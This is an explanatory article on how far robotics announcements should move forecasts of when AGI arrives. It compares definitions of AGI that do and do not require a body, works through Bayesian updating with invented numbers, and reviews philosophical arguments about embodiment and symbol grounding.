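# Can one robotics result shorten AGI timelines? How to weigh claims that a laboratory advance brings general intelligence closer

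## What the claim says, and which definitions of AGI involve a body

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that could do most or all of what people can do with their minds and, on some definitions, with their bodies. There is no agreed test for AGI, but researchers, companies and forecasters publish estimates of when it will arrive. News from robotics laboratories often comes with the suggestion that it will now arrive sooner.

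The humanoid robot maker 1X (2026) announced new software for its NEO robot in January 2026 and presented it as a big advance towards "a future where robots can teach themselves to do anything a human can". The Blaze's *NO HANDS* covered a bolder announcement by Integral AI, a Japanese firm led by a former Google employee. Integral AI described its system as an AGI model and said that the system learns new skills without human help and had passed markers the firm had defined itself.

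The reasoning behind such news is that a robot has done something new, that what it did lies on the way to AGI, and that AGI will therefore come sooner than people thought. The announcement covers only the first step, so readers usually have to supply the second themselves. Whether they can depends on what AGI means, and published definitions differ on whether it requires a body.

In the claim, "sooner" refers to an AGI timeline, which is a probability distribution over the date AGI arrives. People tend to quote only the median, the date with half the probability before it, which doesn't show how spread out the distribution is. On Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast public questions, the August 2025 community forecast for *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median of July 2032. A quarter of the probability fell before the end of November 2027 and another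 quarter after December 2041, including 1.4% after 2199. A result shortens a timeline when it gives a forecaster reason to move probability from later dates to earlier ones. A result doesn't do this just by being a step toward AGI, because the forecaster already expected some steps.

Embodiment means having a body, physical or simulated, through which a system senses and acts. Multimodal sensing means learning from several kinds of input, such as images, sound, touch and text. In self-directed learning, the system chooses its own goals or practice and gathers its own data. Companies use this last idea loosely. 1X says NEO's new software uses a video model to turn a request into a robot skill, so a person still picks the goal.

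### Definitions with and without a body

Two Metaculus questions differ in just this respect. The older one opened in January 2020 as Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, and it now has the more modest title of "weakly general AI". Its resolution criteria, the written conditions by which the site settles a forecasting question, originally called for "a single unified software system" with four abilities:

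- It passes a Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person in conversation, of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize.
- It scores 90% or more on "a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge", a set of language puzzles that call for common sense.
- It reaches the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, "using just images of the exam pages" and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
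- It learns the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the standard controls, and explores all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

None of this requires a robot. The closest thing to a body is the character in the game, which is a minimal form of embodiment if simulated bodies count.

The question about the "first general AI system" opened seven months later and does include a robot. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a prediction-market site, gives the condition in full. The system must assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or an equivalent, on its own when equipped with suitable actuators (the motors and grippers that move things) and given human-readable instructions. It must also pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with images and audio, average 90% on a wide set of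 exam-style questions, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, which preserves the Metaculus page as of March 2026, has the same robot condition. Both versions require only a single demonstration.

Because of that leniency, a developer who trained a system hard on model kits might satisfy the condition with one good run, even though its wording refers to general robotic capabilities. The system must also be unified, so that it can, for example, report its progress and identify objects during the assembly. This requirement excludes four separate programs under one name, but a single network that has practised four tasks could still meet it, even if it would fail at a fifth.

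Because a system must meet all four conditions, the date of "general AI" on this question is the date of the slowest one. The arithmetic sets a ceiling on what robotics news can do:

P(all four by 2032) = P(other three by 2032) × P(robot condition by 2032, given the other three)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster puts the first factor at 60% and the second at 70%, which gives a product of 42%. A demonstration that made the robot condition certain would raise the product only to 60%. A forecaster who already expected the robot condition to be met early would barely change their estimate.

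Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), the current page of the older question, showed a median of 17 October 2027 for weakly general AI in October 2025, and a median of June 2033 for the newer question, which requires a robot to assemble a model Ferrari. The newer question also adds a harder Turing test and a programming condition, so the gap of more than five years can't be attributed to the robot requirement alone.

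The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a definition of AGI that deliberately excludes physical work. Its survey of April and May 2026 defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile human professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in "every primarily non-physical occupation", at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Because the definition restricts both occupations and tasks, it excludes even the manual parts of an office job.

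The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the survey's panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the median forecast for when is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have a strong record of accurate forecasts. Multiplying the experts' 80% by the 50% chance implied by their median year gives very roughly a 40% chance by 2050. These dates are far later than the Metaculus ones, although the survey's definition doesn't require a robot. The survey and Metaculus used different forecasters, which may explain part of the gap, but top professional performance in every desk job is also plausibly harder to achieve than assembling one model car.

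*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) offers another definition that does not require a body, based on a battery of psychological tests. It defines AGI as a system that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It divides cognition into ten abilities, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, each worth 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, and both scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience. The tests cover text, images and sound. They exclude touch and motor skill because the score is meant to rate a mind regardless of the quality of the sensors and motors attached to it.

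The theory of human abilities behind the score didn't require that choice. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) gives the fuller list by the psychologist Kevin McGrew, who also co-wrote the AGI definition. The list's sixteen broad abilities include tactile, kinesthetic and psychomotor ones. Hendrycks and colleagues put physical work under a separate heading, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people. A forecasting report from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, drew a similar line, treating AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and for no more money.

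OpenAI's 2018 charter, as quoted by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition doesn't mention bodies, so whether AGI needs one depends on how much valuable work is physical. Software without robots could qualify only if physical work makes up less than half of the total. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* describes the wider problem that people can argue over which tasks count and which humans set the standard. Google DeepMind's 2023 scale of AGI levels, which METR also summarises, refers to non-physical tasks. A few definitions do require physical abilities. *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI*, a commentator's running estimate, includes the ability to act on the physical world, though the commentator concedes that this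 is stricter than usual.

### How a robotics result could bear on a timeline

A robotics result could shorten AGI timelines in three ways. It may meet part of the definition of AGI, supply an ingredient that general intelligence needs, or reveal a learning method that applies far outside robotics.

Fulfilling part of the definition is the most direct of these, and it is open only where the definition has a physical part. A small forecasting question shows it in pure form. Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* lists two laboratory releases of April 2026 among the factors that hasten the date, Physical Intelligence's newest robot model and Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6. Robot assembly is the whole of that question, so progress in robot assembly counts in full. (Only 19 people had forecast it, with a median of August 2030, so the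 number itself deserves little weight.)

If the goal is to replace all human labour, the robots also have to exist in large numbers. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation published in the magazine Asterisk, one speaker guessed that it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a working humanoid prototype to between 100 million and a billion affordable, repairable machines. On that view, a laboratory success could bring full replacement closer, but replacement would still come long after the demonstration.

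Even under a purely mental definition of AGI, a robotics result can matter if it supplies an ingredient of general intelligence. One candidate is long-term memory storage, which Hendrycks and colleagues call perhaps the most significant bottleneck. Some roboticists are pursuing something close to it. KrASIA's *What, exactly, should count as the "ChatGPT moment" for embodied intelligence?* reports the answer Wang He, the founder of the robotics company Galbot, gave in August 2026. He said that robots should succeed with places, objects or tasks that were absent from training, that ordinary users should be able to teach them new movements, and that they should continue learning over time. A robot that kept learning for months without losing what it knew before would matter outside robotics. The argument that it brings AGI closer would still have to assume that general intelligence requires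 this ingredient and that nobody could get it as easily from software alone. Philosophers and cognitive scientists have long disputed whether a body is itself such an ingredient.

To show that a learning method works beyond robots, its developers need evidence from outside robotics, such as a language model that improves when trained the same way. So far, much of the borrowing has gone the other way, from other areas of AI into robotics. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, describes how Physical Intelligence, Figure and Google DeepMind build their robot models on top of models already trained on images and text, while 1X starts from a video generator. All four expect broad pretraining, an initial round of training on large and varied data, to produce better robots than training from scratch on each task. Epoch AI sees early evidence that this approach is working for robots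 that handle objects, as it did for language in the last decade. A robot success of this kind doesn't provide a new method, but it is evidence that a known one applies more widely than had been shown, which should matter somewhat to forecasters who doubted that it would.

### One result, several definitions

In April 2026, Physical Intelligence released π0.7, a vision-language-action model, which is a neural network that takes images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. According to the company's announcement, reproduced in ForkLog's *Former Google Engineers Unveil AI for Robots with 'Untrained' Skills* (2026), the model could make a new robot fold shirts even though the company had no shirt-folding data for that robot. If this claim is true exactly as stated, its direct bearing on AGI depends on how AGI is defined.

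| Definition of AGI | Physical ability | Direct bearing of the shirt-folding |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, first general AI system | Required: assemble a model car | Some evidence on one condition of four |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Not required | None |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Excluded | None |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, AGI score | Excluded | None |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, Replacement AI | Required for almost all tasks | Some evidence on one household task |
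| OpenAI's charter | Unstated | Depends on how much valuable work is physical |

The effect should be modest even in the first row. Small errors matter less with cloth than with a scale model, whose many small parts have to fit together. The Metaculus question on building a computer lists the need for millimetre precision with several components at once as a factor that delays the date.

Someone who holds the Forecasting Research Institute's definition could watch a robot fold every shirt in a laundry and have no direct reason to change their forecast. To treat the result as indirect evidence, they would have to argue that whatever let π0.7 carry a skill over to an unfamiliar machine will also help software with work such as accountancy. A measured gain in accountancy from the same training would support that argument, but the folded shirts do not.

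## How far one result should move a forecast

In *Absence of Evidence*, Downey says an observation supports a hypothesis when it is more likely under that hypothesis than under the alternative. So a robot result is evidence that AGI is near only if the result is more likely when AGI is near than when it isn't. The likelihood ratio shows how much more likely the result is. It equals the probability of the result if AGI is near, divided by its probability if AGI isn't near.

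Bayes' rule turns this ratio into a new forecast. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The numbers in this example are invented. A forecaster gives a 30% chance of AGI by a certain year, so the odds are 0.30 / 0.70, or about 0.43. A laboratory then gets a robot to do something new. The forecaster thinks such a result had a 20% chance of appearing by now if AGI is that near, and a 5% chance if it is not. Multiplying the odds by the ratio of those chances, 0.20 / 0.05 = 4, raises them to about 1.71, which is a probability of 63%.

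This is a large change for one robotics result, and it depends heavily on the 5% estimate of how often laboratories would get such a result even if AGI were not close. If that estimate were 15%, the ratio would be 1.33 and the forecast would rise only to 36%. People watching a demonstration can easily imagine how it fits with AGI being close and forget to consider this number. We should also generally expect modest ratios when the question is about a date. "No AGI by 2035" includes AGI arriving in 2036, and a world with AGI in 2036 would probably have much the same robots today as a world with AGI in 2034.

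The starting probability, or prior, matters too. With the same ratio of 4, a forecaster who began at 10% would end at 31%, and one who began at 60% would end at 86%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes a long dispute over priors, in which one camp accepts any consistent prior and others want further restrictions. So two people can agree on how strong the evidence from a robotics result is and still disagree afterwards about the probability of AGI.

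### Announcements and results

Usually a reader doesn't have the result, only an announcement of it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company issues its announcement 90% of the time when the result is real and 30% of the time when it is not. The announcement can then come about in two ways, and the forecaster has to add them up:

P(announcement if AGI is near) = 0.20 × 0.9 + 0.80 × 0.3 = 0.42

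P(announcement if AGI is not near) = 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.33

The ratio is now 0.42 / 0.33, or about 1.27, which raises the forecast from 30% to 35%. The announcement is weak evidence because real results are rare in this example. Most of the time there is no real result, and an unfounded announcement follows in 30% of those cases, so an announced result has only about a 24% chance of being real.

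If the company issued unfounded announcements 5% of the time, the same announcement would take the forecast to about 50%. The track record of the source is therefore worth a lot, and so is waiting for someone else to repeat the result, which could take the forecaster most of the way to 63%. (The 30% is made up, though researchers have measured exaggeration in real press releases.)

A result can also be wrong even if nobody exaggerated it. Robot trials are slow, and *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), a paper on comparing robot control systems, puts the usual number at 10 to 60 per evaluation. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that the difference between 60% and 70% success over 20 trials may be noise. Fourteen successes in 20 are only about 1.5 times as probable if a robot's true success rate is 70% as they are if it is 60%, and a likelihood ratio that small is weak evidence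 of a real difference. Even this ratio assumes that the trials are independent, and *Physical AI* notes that a shared setup or operator can make their results alike.

Readers often can't do this calculation because the numbers are missing. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) criticizes papers for commonly reporting a success rate with little or no information about the number of runs, the starting conditions or what counted as success. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveys 113 methods for controlling robot hands, and only 70 of the papers give the number of trials behind a reported rate.

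People who mistake an announcement for a result overreact, but people also underreact to strong evidence. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, gave 500 people a single signal about which of two equally likely states was true, using 16 different signal strengths. People overreacted to signals with a likelihood ratio below 1.5 and underreacted to signals with a ratio of 2 or more. They treated the weakest signals as about twice as strong as they were.

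The invented announcement, at 1.27, is in the range where people overreacted, and the confirmed result, at 4, is in the range where they underreacted. If the curve that Augenblick and colleagues fitted to their data applies here, people would move to about 37% after the announcement instead of the correct 35%, and to about 57% after the result instead of the correct 63%. Both errors are much smaller than the error of treating the announcement as if it were the result. This comparison is only suggestive, because nobody knows the true strength of a robot result.

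### Expected successes and missing ones

Even a real and impressive result should move a forecast little if the forecaster already expected it. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the opposite example of the 1919 solar eclipse, when Arthur Eddington's expeditions observed the bending of light that Einstein's general relativity implies. The observation surprised physicists and moved them a long way towards the theory. If they had been nearly sure of seeing the bending whether or not the theory was right, the observation would have been almost no evidence for it.

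There is a simple limit on how much an expected success can do. The chance that AGI is near and the success also happens can't be greater than the chance that AGI is near. It follows that:

P(AGI is near, given the success) ≤ P(AGI is near) / P(success)

A forecaster who started at 30% and gave the success an 80% chance can't go above 37.5% after seeing it, however striking the video is. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes the same limit in a 2023 essay on AI risk, where he says that forecasters should never think there is more than a 50% chance that their probability will later double, or more than a 10% chance that it will rise tenfold.

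Carlsmith also describes how he broke the rule. When researchers put 25 AI characters into a small simulated town, seeing it made him more inclined to believe that our own world is a simulation, although a year earlier he would have been very confident that he would see something like this. A video of a robot tidying a kitchen may well have a similar effect on the AGI forecast of someone who has expected such robots for years. If it does, either the earlier forecast was too low or the new one is too high. Carlsmith tends to trust the later judgement because it draws on more data, but he accepts that seeing something up close can also bias people.

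The limit comes from a broader rule called conservation of expected evidence. The name comes from Read the Sequences' *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI. The average of the probabilities one might hold after looking, weighted by how likely each outcome is, must equal the probability one holds before looking:

P(AGI is near) = P(near, given success) × P(success) + P(near, given no success) × P(no success)

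In the first example, the chance of a real result was 0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 9.5%. A result raises the forecast from 30% to 63%, so its absence must lower it to about 26.5%. The forecaster can still predict the likely direction of the change, because the 90.5% chance of a slight fall balances the 9.5% chance of a large rise.

When a success is likely, it moves a forecast less than a failure would. Suppose a forecaster thinks robots have a 95% chance of being able to do some household task by next year if AGI is near, and an 85% chance if it isn't. Seeing a robot do the task would raise a 30% forecast that AGI is near to about 32%. If the year went by with no such robot, the forecast should fall to 12.5%. People who expect AGI soon, and expect capable robots on the way to it, therefore risk a large drop in their forecast each year, even though successes barely raise it.

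Yudkowsky's example of breaking the rule comes from the priest Friedrich Spee, who wrote in 1631 about the trials of accused witches. A bad life counted as proof of a woman's guilt, and so did a good one, because witches were thought to pretend to be virtuous. A forecaster can make the same mistake by treating a robot's success as evidence that AGI is close, then responding to disappointing robots by saying that AGI will come from software anyway.

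People who think that reasoning and planning matter most often accept the second half of this pattern, that slow progress in robotics is not evidence about AGI. That view is consistent if robots are just as likely to improve quickly whether AGI is near or far. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so a robotics breakthrough shouldn't move the forecast either. Someone who would move from 30% to 63% on a breakthrough should lower their forecast at least slightly if none comes.

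How much the absence of a breakthrough should lower a forecast depends on how likely the breakthrough was. The absence of one that had a 9.5% chance lowers the forecast by 3.5 percentage points, so slow progress in robotics can be weak evidence even if this success is strong evidence. The absence of a breakthrough that nearly everyone expected would lower the forecast more.

Robotics may be slow for reasons that have nothing to do with intelligence, such as expensive hardware or a shortage of recordings to train on. This weakens the evidence from slow progress, but it also weakens the evidence from success, since a robot might have improved because motors got cheaper or somebody paid for more recordings. Carlsmith makes a similar complaint about people who accept observations in favour of their view but expect to stay just as confident when those observations fail to appear.

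A forecaster's record can show overreaction before anyone knows when AGI will arrive. Augenblick and colleagues compare a forecast's movement, which is the sum of its squared changes, with the uncertainty it removes, which is the fall in p × (1 − p), where p is the forecast probability. For a forecaster who follows Bayes' rule, the two are equal on average. Someone who goes from 30% to 40% after each robot demonstration and back to 30% in the quiet months, five times over, has a total movement of 0.10 and has removed no uncertainty. One such record could be chance, but a repeated pattern of them is evidence of overreaction.

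In data on sports betting and stock options, Augenblick and colleagues found too much movement when the outcome was far off and too little when it was close. Many forecasts place AGI far off, which is some reason to be more suspicious of large swings than of small ones.

### Several results at once

News about robots often comes in clusters, and three successes in a month can look like three separate reasons to expect AGI sooner. If two results each have a ratio of 4 and are independent, one may multiply the ratios, and the pair takes a forecast of 30% to 87%. If they are not independent, the second ratio has to take the first result as given:

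ratio for both = ratio for the first × ratio for the second, given the first

Suppose the second laboratory used the same model and the same data. Once the first has succeeded, the second might have a 90% chance of success if AGI is near and a 75% chance if it isn't. Its ratio is then 1.2, and the two results together give a forecast of 67%, only slightly more than the 63% from the first alone.

Sharing of this kind is common in robotics. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) reports that many academic models of this type learned from Open X-Embodiment, which pools more than a million robot recordings from 21 institutions. One of these models, OpenVLA, has become a starting point for other projects. One project taught it to reason in words before moving, and another changed how it learns and produces movements. Both reported large gains, but both depended on what OpenVLA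 had already learned. The paper adds that most industrial models train mainly on their companies' own data, so successes at two companies may be more independent than successes at two universities.

Research on robot hands is even narrower. In Abuelsamen's survey, 54 of the 113 methods use the same general training approach, most of them in one simulator, and nearly all the experiments use one of four hands. If the simulator misrepresents how fingers touch objects, the mistake could affect dozens of papers.

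When a second laboratory repeats a result with the same data, it gives good evidence that the first one didn't just get lucky, which was the main doubt in the announcement example. It gives much less evidence that AGI is near. A forecaster should therefore use the repetition to become more confident in the original result, but not count it again as separate evidence about AGI.

Selection also weakens the evidence from a success. Suppose a laboratory has a new training method that may be a real advance. On any one task, the method has a 30% chance of an impressive success if it is an advance and a 10% chance if it isn't. A success on a task the laboratory named beforehand is therefore three times as likely if the method is an advance, a ratio of 3. Suppose instead that the laboratory tries ten independent tasks and publishes a video if any of them works. The chance of a video is 97% if the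 method is an advance and 65% if it isn't, so the ratio falls to about 1.5. The robot does the same thing in both videos, but the viewer of the second doesn't know about the other nine tasks.

Readers face the same problem if ten laboratories try one task each and journalists report only on the one that succeeded, even though no laboratory chose its best attempt. A count of successes out of all attempts would restore most of the lost information, so the lack of trial numbers in Abuelsamen's survey is more serious than it may look.

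### When robots are only part of what AGI needs

All of this concerns the probability of AGI by a given year. A forecaster may also want to know how many years a result takes off a timeline, which depends partly on whether robotics is holding AGI up.

If a definition of AGI has a cognitive part and a physical part, AGI arrives when the later of the two is ready. Suppose the cognitive part will be ready in 2028, 2034 or 2040 and the physical part in 2030, 2036 or 2042, with all dates equally likely and the two parts independent. This gives nine equally likely combinations, and the average date of AGI is 2038.0. Now suppose a robotics result makes every physical date three years earlier. The table gives the date of AGI before and after.

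| Cognitive part ready | Physical part: 2030 becomes 2027 | Physical part: 2036 becomes 2033 | Physical part: 2042 becomes 2039 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2030 → 2028 | 2036 → 2033 | 2042 → 2039 |
| 2034 | 2034 → 2034 | 2036 → 2034 | 2042 → 2039 |
| 2040 | 2040 → 2040 | 2040 → 2040 | 2042 → 2040 |

Moving the robotics dates three years earlier moves the average AGI date only 1.7 years earlier, to about 2036.3. In three of the nine combinations, AGI arrives the full three years sooner. In another three, it arrives two years sooner, because the cognitive part then becomes the bottleneck. In the remaining three, the date doesn't change, because the cognitive part was already the bottleneck. The median moves by only one year, from 2040 to 2039. Even if capable robots arrived tomorrow, the average could not fall below 2034, the average date of the cognitive part.

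The assumption of independence matters here. If the same advances in AI drive both parts, so that an early cognitive date always goes with an early physical one, the average starts at 2036 and falls by two years. If the definition of AGI has no physical part, as in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, an earlier physical date does not by itself change the forecast, and the robotics result could matter only as evidence about the cognitive date.

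### When a large update is right

A single robotics result can sometimes justify a large change in a forecast. Suppose a result has a 20% chance of appearing if AGI is near and a 1% chance if it isn't. Because the result is 20 times as likely if AGI is near, a forecaster who gave near-term AGI a 30% chance should raise that to about 90%. The same forecaster should have expected this result with a probability of only about 7%, so such results should be rare. If one does appear, moving only to 40% is as much of an error as jumping to 63% because of a press release.

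Results that would move a forecast far can be hard to find, even when people look for them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 project in which 22 people spent eight weeks searching for questions whose answers would change their minds, mostly ones that would resolve by 2030. They disagreed about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, not about the date of AGI. The median pair of participants differed by 22.7 percentage points, and they expected one of the best questions to narrow that gap by about 1.2 points. Progress in many AI capabilities did not seem to be a strong source of disagreement.

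That figure is an average over the possible answers, so an unlikely answer could still change minds a great deal. The institute suggests looking for such events in future work. For AGI timelines, a good place to look is a forecaster's reason for expecting AGI late. Someone may put most of their probability after 2045 because they think robots can't cope with unfamiliar homes until somebody invents a new way of learning, and that general intelligence needs the same invention. If a robot trained by known methods then worked reliably in hundreds of unfamiliar homes, with outsiders choosing the homes and counting the failures, this person should move their forecast much earlier. Someone who expects AGI late because of slow progress in scientific reasoning would have much less reason to change theirs.

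## Does general intelligence need a body?

The embodiment thesis is the claim that nothing can be generally intelligent without a body. If it is true, reaching AGI requires robotics, or something like it, even when the definition of AGI covers only mental work. Otherwise, a forecaster who uses that definition needs some other reason to care about robots.

People in this debate mean different things by "a body". Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, the report of a workshop of neuroscientists and AI researchers, count a simulated system as embodied if it senses its environment, acts on it and gets feedback. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, reserve the word for "spatial presence in the physical world". An agent that learns to walk inside a physics simulator is embodied only under the workshop's definition. So even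 a proof that intelligence needs a body in the workshop's sense wouldn't show that it needs a robot.

### Learning by acting in the world

The roboticist Rodney Brooks made a well-known engineering case for bodies in his 1991 paper "Intelligence without Representation". Many researchers worked on specialised parts of intelligence and hoped that the parts would one day fit together. A later article, *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*, quotes Brooks's objection that human-level intelligence is too complex and poorly understood to be "correctly decomposed into the right subpieces at the moment". A reasoning module built on its own might not correspond to any real part of intelligence.

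Brooks wanted instead to build complete creatures, with real sensors and motors from the start, and to add abilities in layers. Robots of this kind made little or no use of internal symbols, and the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad lists them among the early rivals to symbol-based AI. Brooks later applied this approach to a humanoid robot, Cog.

Large language models are the best evidence that Brooks's order of work isn't the only way to make progress. They learn from text without sensors or motors, and Fellous and colleagues accept that they match or beat people on many language tasks, although the workshop favours embodiment. Brooks's warning about parts has held up better, since the workshop also describes these models as fragile under small changes that wouldn't trouble a person.

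Someone who agrees with Brooks should care most about complete robots that cope in places nobody has prepared for them. A robot hand that does one task on a bench is another isolated part, however well it works. Brooks's followers should also lose confidence in the plan if complete robots stayed stuck at simple behaviour while software took on more and more mental work.

More recently, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* that vulnerability leads an embodied agent to generalise. Its sensors, motors and decision-making are part of the world, so the world can damage them, sometimes permanently. To last, the agent has to keep many options open. They argue that this pushes it to learn what causes what, because causal knowledge still helps when circumstances change and a memorised response may not.

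The idea is still a proposal. Christov-Moore and colleagues outline a way to study it in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards. A simulated agent could also face permanent losses. But if they are right, the usual demonstration robot lacks what matters, the risk of permanent loss, because people repair it and reset the scene after each failure. A robot that for months kept itself charged, noticed when its gripper was worn and adjusted how it worked would be much better evidence than one that folded a shirt.

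### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec described what is now called Moravec's paradox. As Ma and Narayanan summarise it, computers handle chess and mathematics fairly easily but need enormous computation for things people find easy, such as grasping an object, socialising or recognising emotions.

A common explanation is that evolution has been improving general abilities such as vision for hundreds of millions of years, but specifically human ones for only hundreds of thousands (Pothos and Widdows, 2025, *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*). Chess may feel difficult because our brains have had little time to adapt to such problems, even if chess requires less computation than vision.

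Moravec's paradox arguably counts against the embodiment thesis. A chess program can reason without being able to pick up a pawn, so at least some reasoning works without movement. The paradox also seems to support the thesis, because a theory of intelligence that leaves out perception and movement leaves out much of what brains evolved to do. But those abilities can be hard to build without being necessary for intelligence.

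Two of the three examples are also dated. Pothos and Widdows cite work in which chatbots recognised emotional states, and an experiment in which judges mistook GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of cases. The chatbots did this without bodies, though typed conversation is only part of social life. Of the three examples, only grasping plainly requires a body of some kind.

If the pattern holds, machines will master desk work before manual work. A forecaster who believes this and includes physical work in AGI should see robotics as the likely bottleneck. If robots then learn to do ordinary handling of objects reliably, that should surprise the forecaster and change their forecast a lot. A forecaster whose definition leaves out physical work already expected clumsy robots alongside capable software, so neither success nor failure in robotics should change their forecast much.

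### All known general intelligences have bodies

Fellous and colleagues hypothesise that general intelligence requires a body, though a body may not be enough. They call humans and animals "proofs by existence" that embodiment may be crucial, since every agreed example of an intelligent agent has a body. They also cite the evolutionary continuity they see between the complex behaviour of octopuses, dolphins and chimpanzees and that of humans.

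Every general intelligence we know of has a body, but this is hardly evidence that general intelligence needs one. All of them evolved, and evolution works on organisms, which all have bodies. We should expect to find only embodied examples whether or not intelligence needs a body, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. These examples also all need food and grow from living cells, and few people think AGI must do either.

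The examples show that a physical system with a body can be generally intelligent, but they leave open whether there are other routes to general intelligence. In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) describes reasoning from such examples as working from a sample of one, because human intelligence is the only general intelligence available to study. Bakshi suggests asking of each proposed requirement whether every general intelligence would need it or humans just happen to have it.

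In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024), the philosopher David Chalmers considers a person who has never had any senses. He knows of no such person, but thinks that one would very likely never develop the ability to think. (Helen Keller, whom people sometimes mention, could touch, smell and taste, and she wasn't born deaf or blind.) His judgment supports the embodiment thesis better than the list of examples does, because it concerns what happens when the senses are missing. It is still a guess about human biology, and a computer needn't develop as a human brain does.

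The workshop's hypothesis is also hard to refute. The workshop broadly describes intelligence as adaptive behaviour that lets an organism "learn, survive and reproduce", which comes close to requiring a body by definition. It also suggests that embodiment may be the key to moving from *simulated* general intelligence, which language models may already show, to *actual* general intelligence. Even if software did every desk job in the world, a defender of the hypothesis could still call its intelligence simulated. Forecasters mostly define AGI by what a system can do, and simulated general intelligence would meet those definitions.

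If general intelligence needs a body but also needs other things, a robotics success should raise a forecast only as far as the lack of a capable body was holding it down. Lasting failure would matter more, because AGI would be impossible without a body. But the failure would have to include simulated bodies, which the workshop's definition allows.

### Symbol grounding

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could mean anything to the computer, rather than only to the people who read them. He compared this to learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every word is defined by more Chinese words, so a learner who knows no Chinese never finds out what any of them mean.

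Harnad (1990) proposed tying the names of categories to sensory representations. These would include "icons", which resemble what the senses take in, and the features that let the senses pick out members of a category. The word "horse" would then connect to how horses look, and could help define other words.

Many critics of language models use a version of an argument that Chalmers sets out: language models lack senses, genuine thought requires senses, so language models lack genuine thought. For forecasting, it matters whether such a critic is talking about meaning or performance. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the debate, describes one group's view that these models produce language "without a grounded grasp of meaning or truth", but a system with that defect could still do an accountant's job.

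As Chalmers quotes them, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller claimed in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language would fail a sufficiently sensitive test because "it lacks the ability to connect its utterances to the world". This is a claim about performance, so it could turn out false, although its defenders could say that any test a system passed was not sensitive enough.

Chalmers replies that text is already connected to the world. People wrote "Obama" partly because of things Obama did, so a system that learns the word from them can refer to him, much as newspaper readers refer to people they have never met. Harnad doesn't think that adding pictures solves the problem. According to Bakshi, he argued in 2024 that it gives the learner a Chinese–image dictionary in which the images are just more encoded data. That objection seems too broad, because it would also apply to the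 data from a robot's camera. But a robot's actions could reveal its mistakes, as when it reaches for what it has labelled a cup and finds a photograph.

Many current robotics successes should worry people who believe that general intelligence needs grounding in a body. Vision-language-action models owe much of their grasp of words like "cup" and "gently" to pretraining on text and images. If a robot using such a model works well in unfamiliar places, then concepts learned without a body connect to the world better than the grounding argument implies, which is a reason to doubt that AGI has to wait for robots. The grounding argument would gain support if a robot learned words through its own sensing and acting, then used them better than a similar system trained on text. It would also gain support if text-trained robots kept failing because they misunderstood ordinary words, but not if they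 failed because of weak motors.

### Thinking without senses

Functionalists hold that intelligence is information processing, regardless of what does the processing. In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon proposed that a suitably organised system of physical symbols is sufficient for general intelligent action. A broader argument is that brains are physical systems and computers can reproduce what any physical system does, so a computer can in principle do anything a brain does. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), an essay arguing that AGI is impossible, holds that this broader argument establishes nothing.

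Brains work on signals from a body. A computer that reproduced a brain would need similar signals, and the obvious way to supply them is to simulate a body too. So even if the argument's premises are true, it would remove the need for flesh and motors, but not the need for a body in the workshop's sense. It also doesn't show when general intelligence will arrive, because a computer that is possible in principle may take centuries to build.

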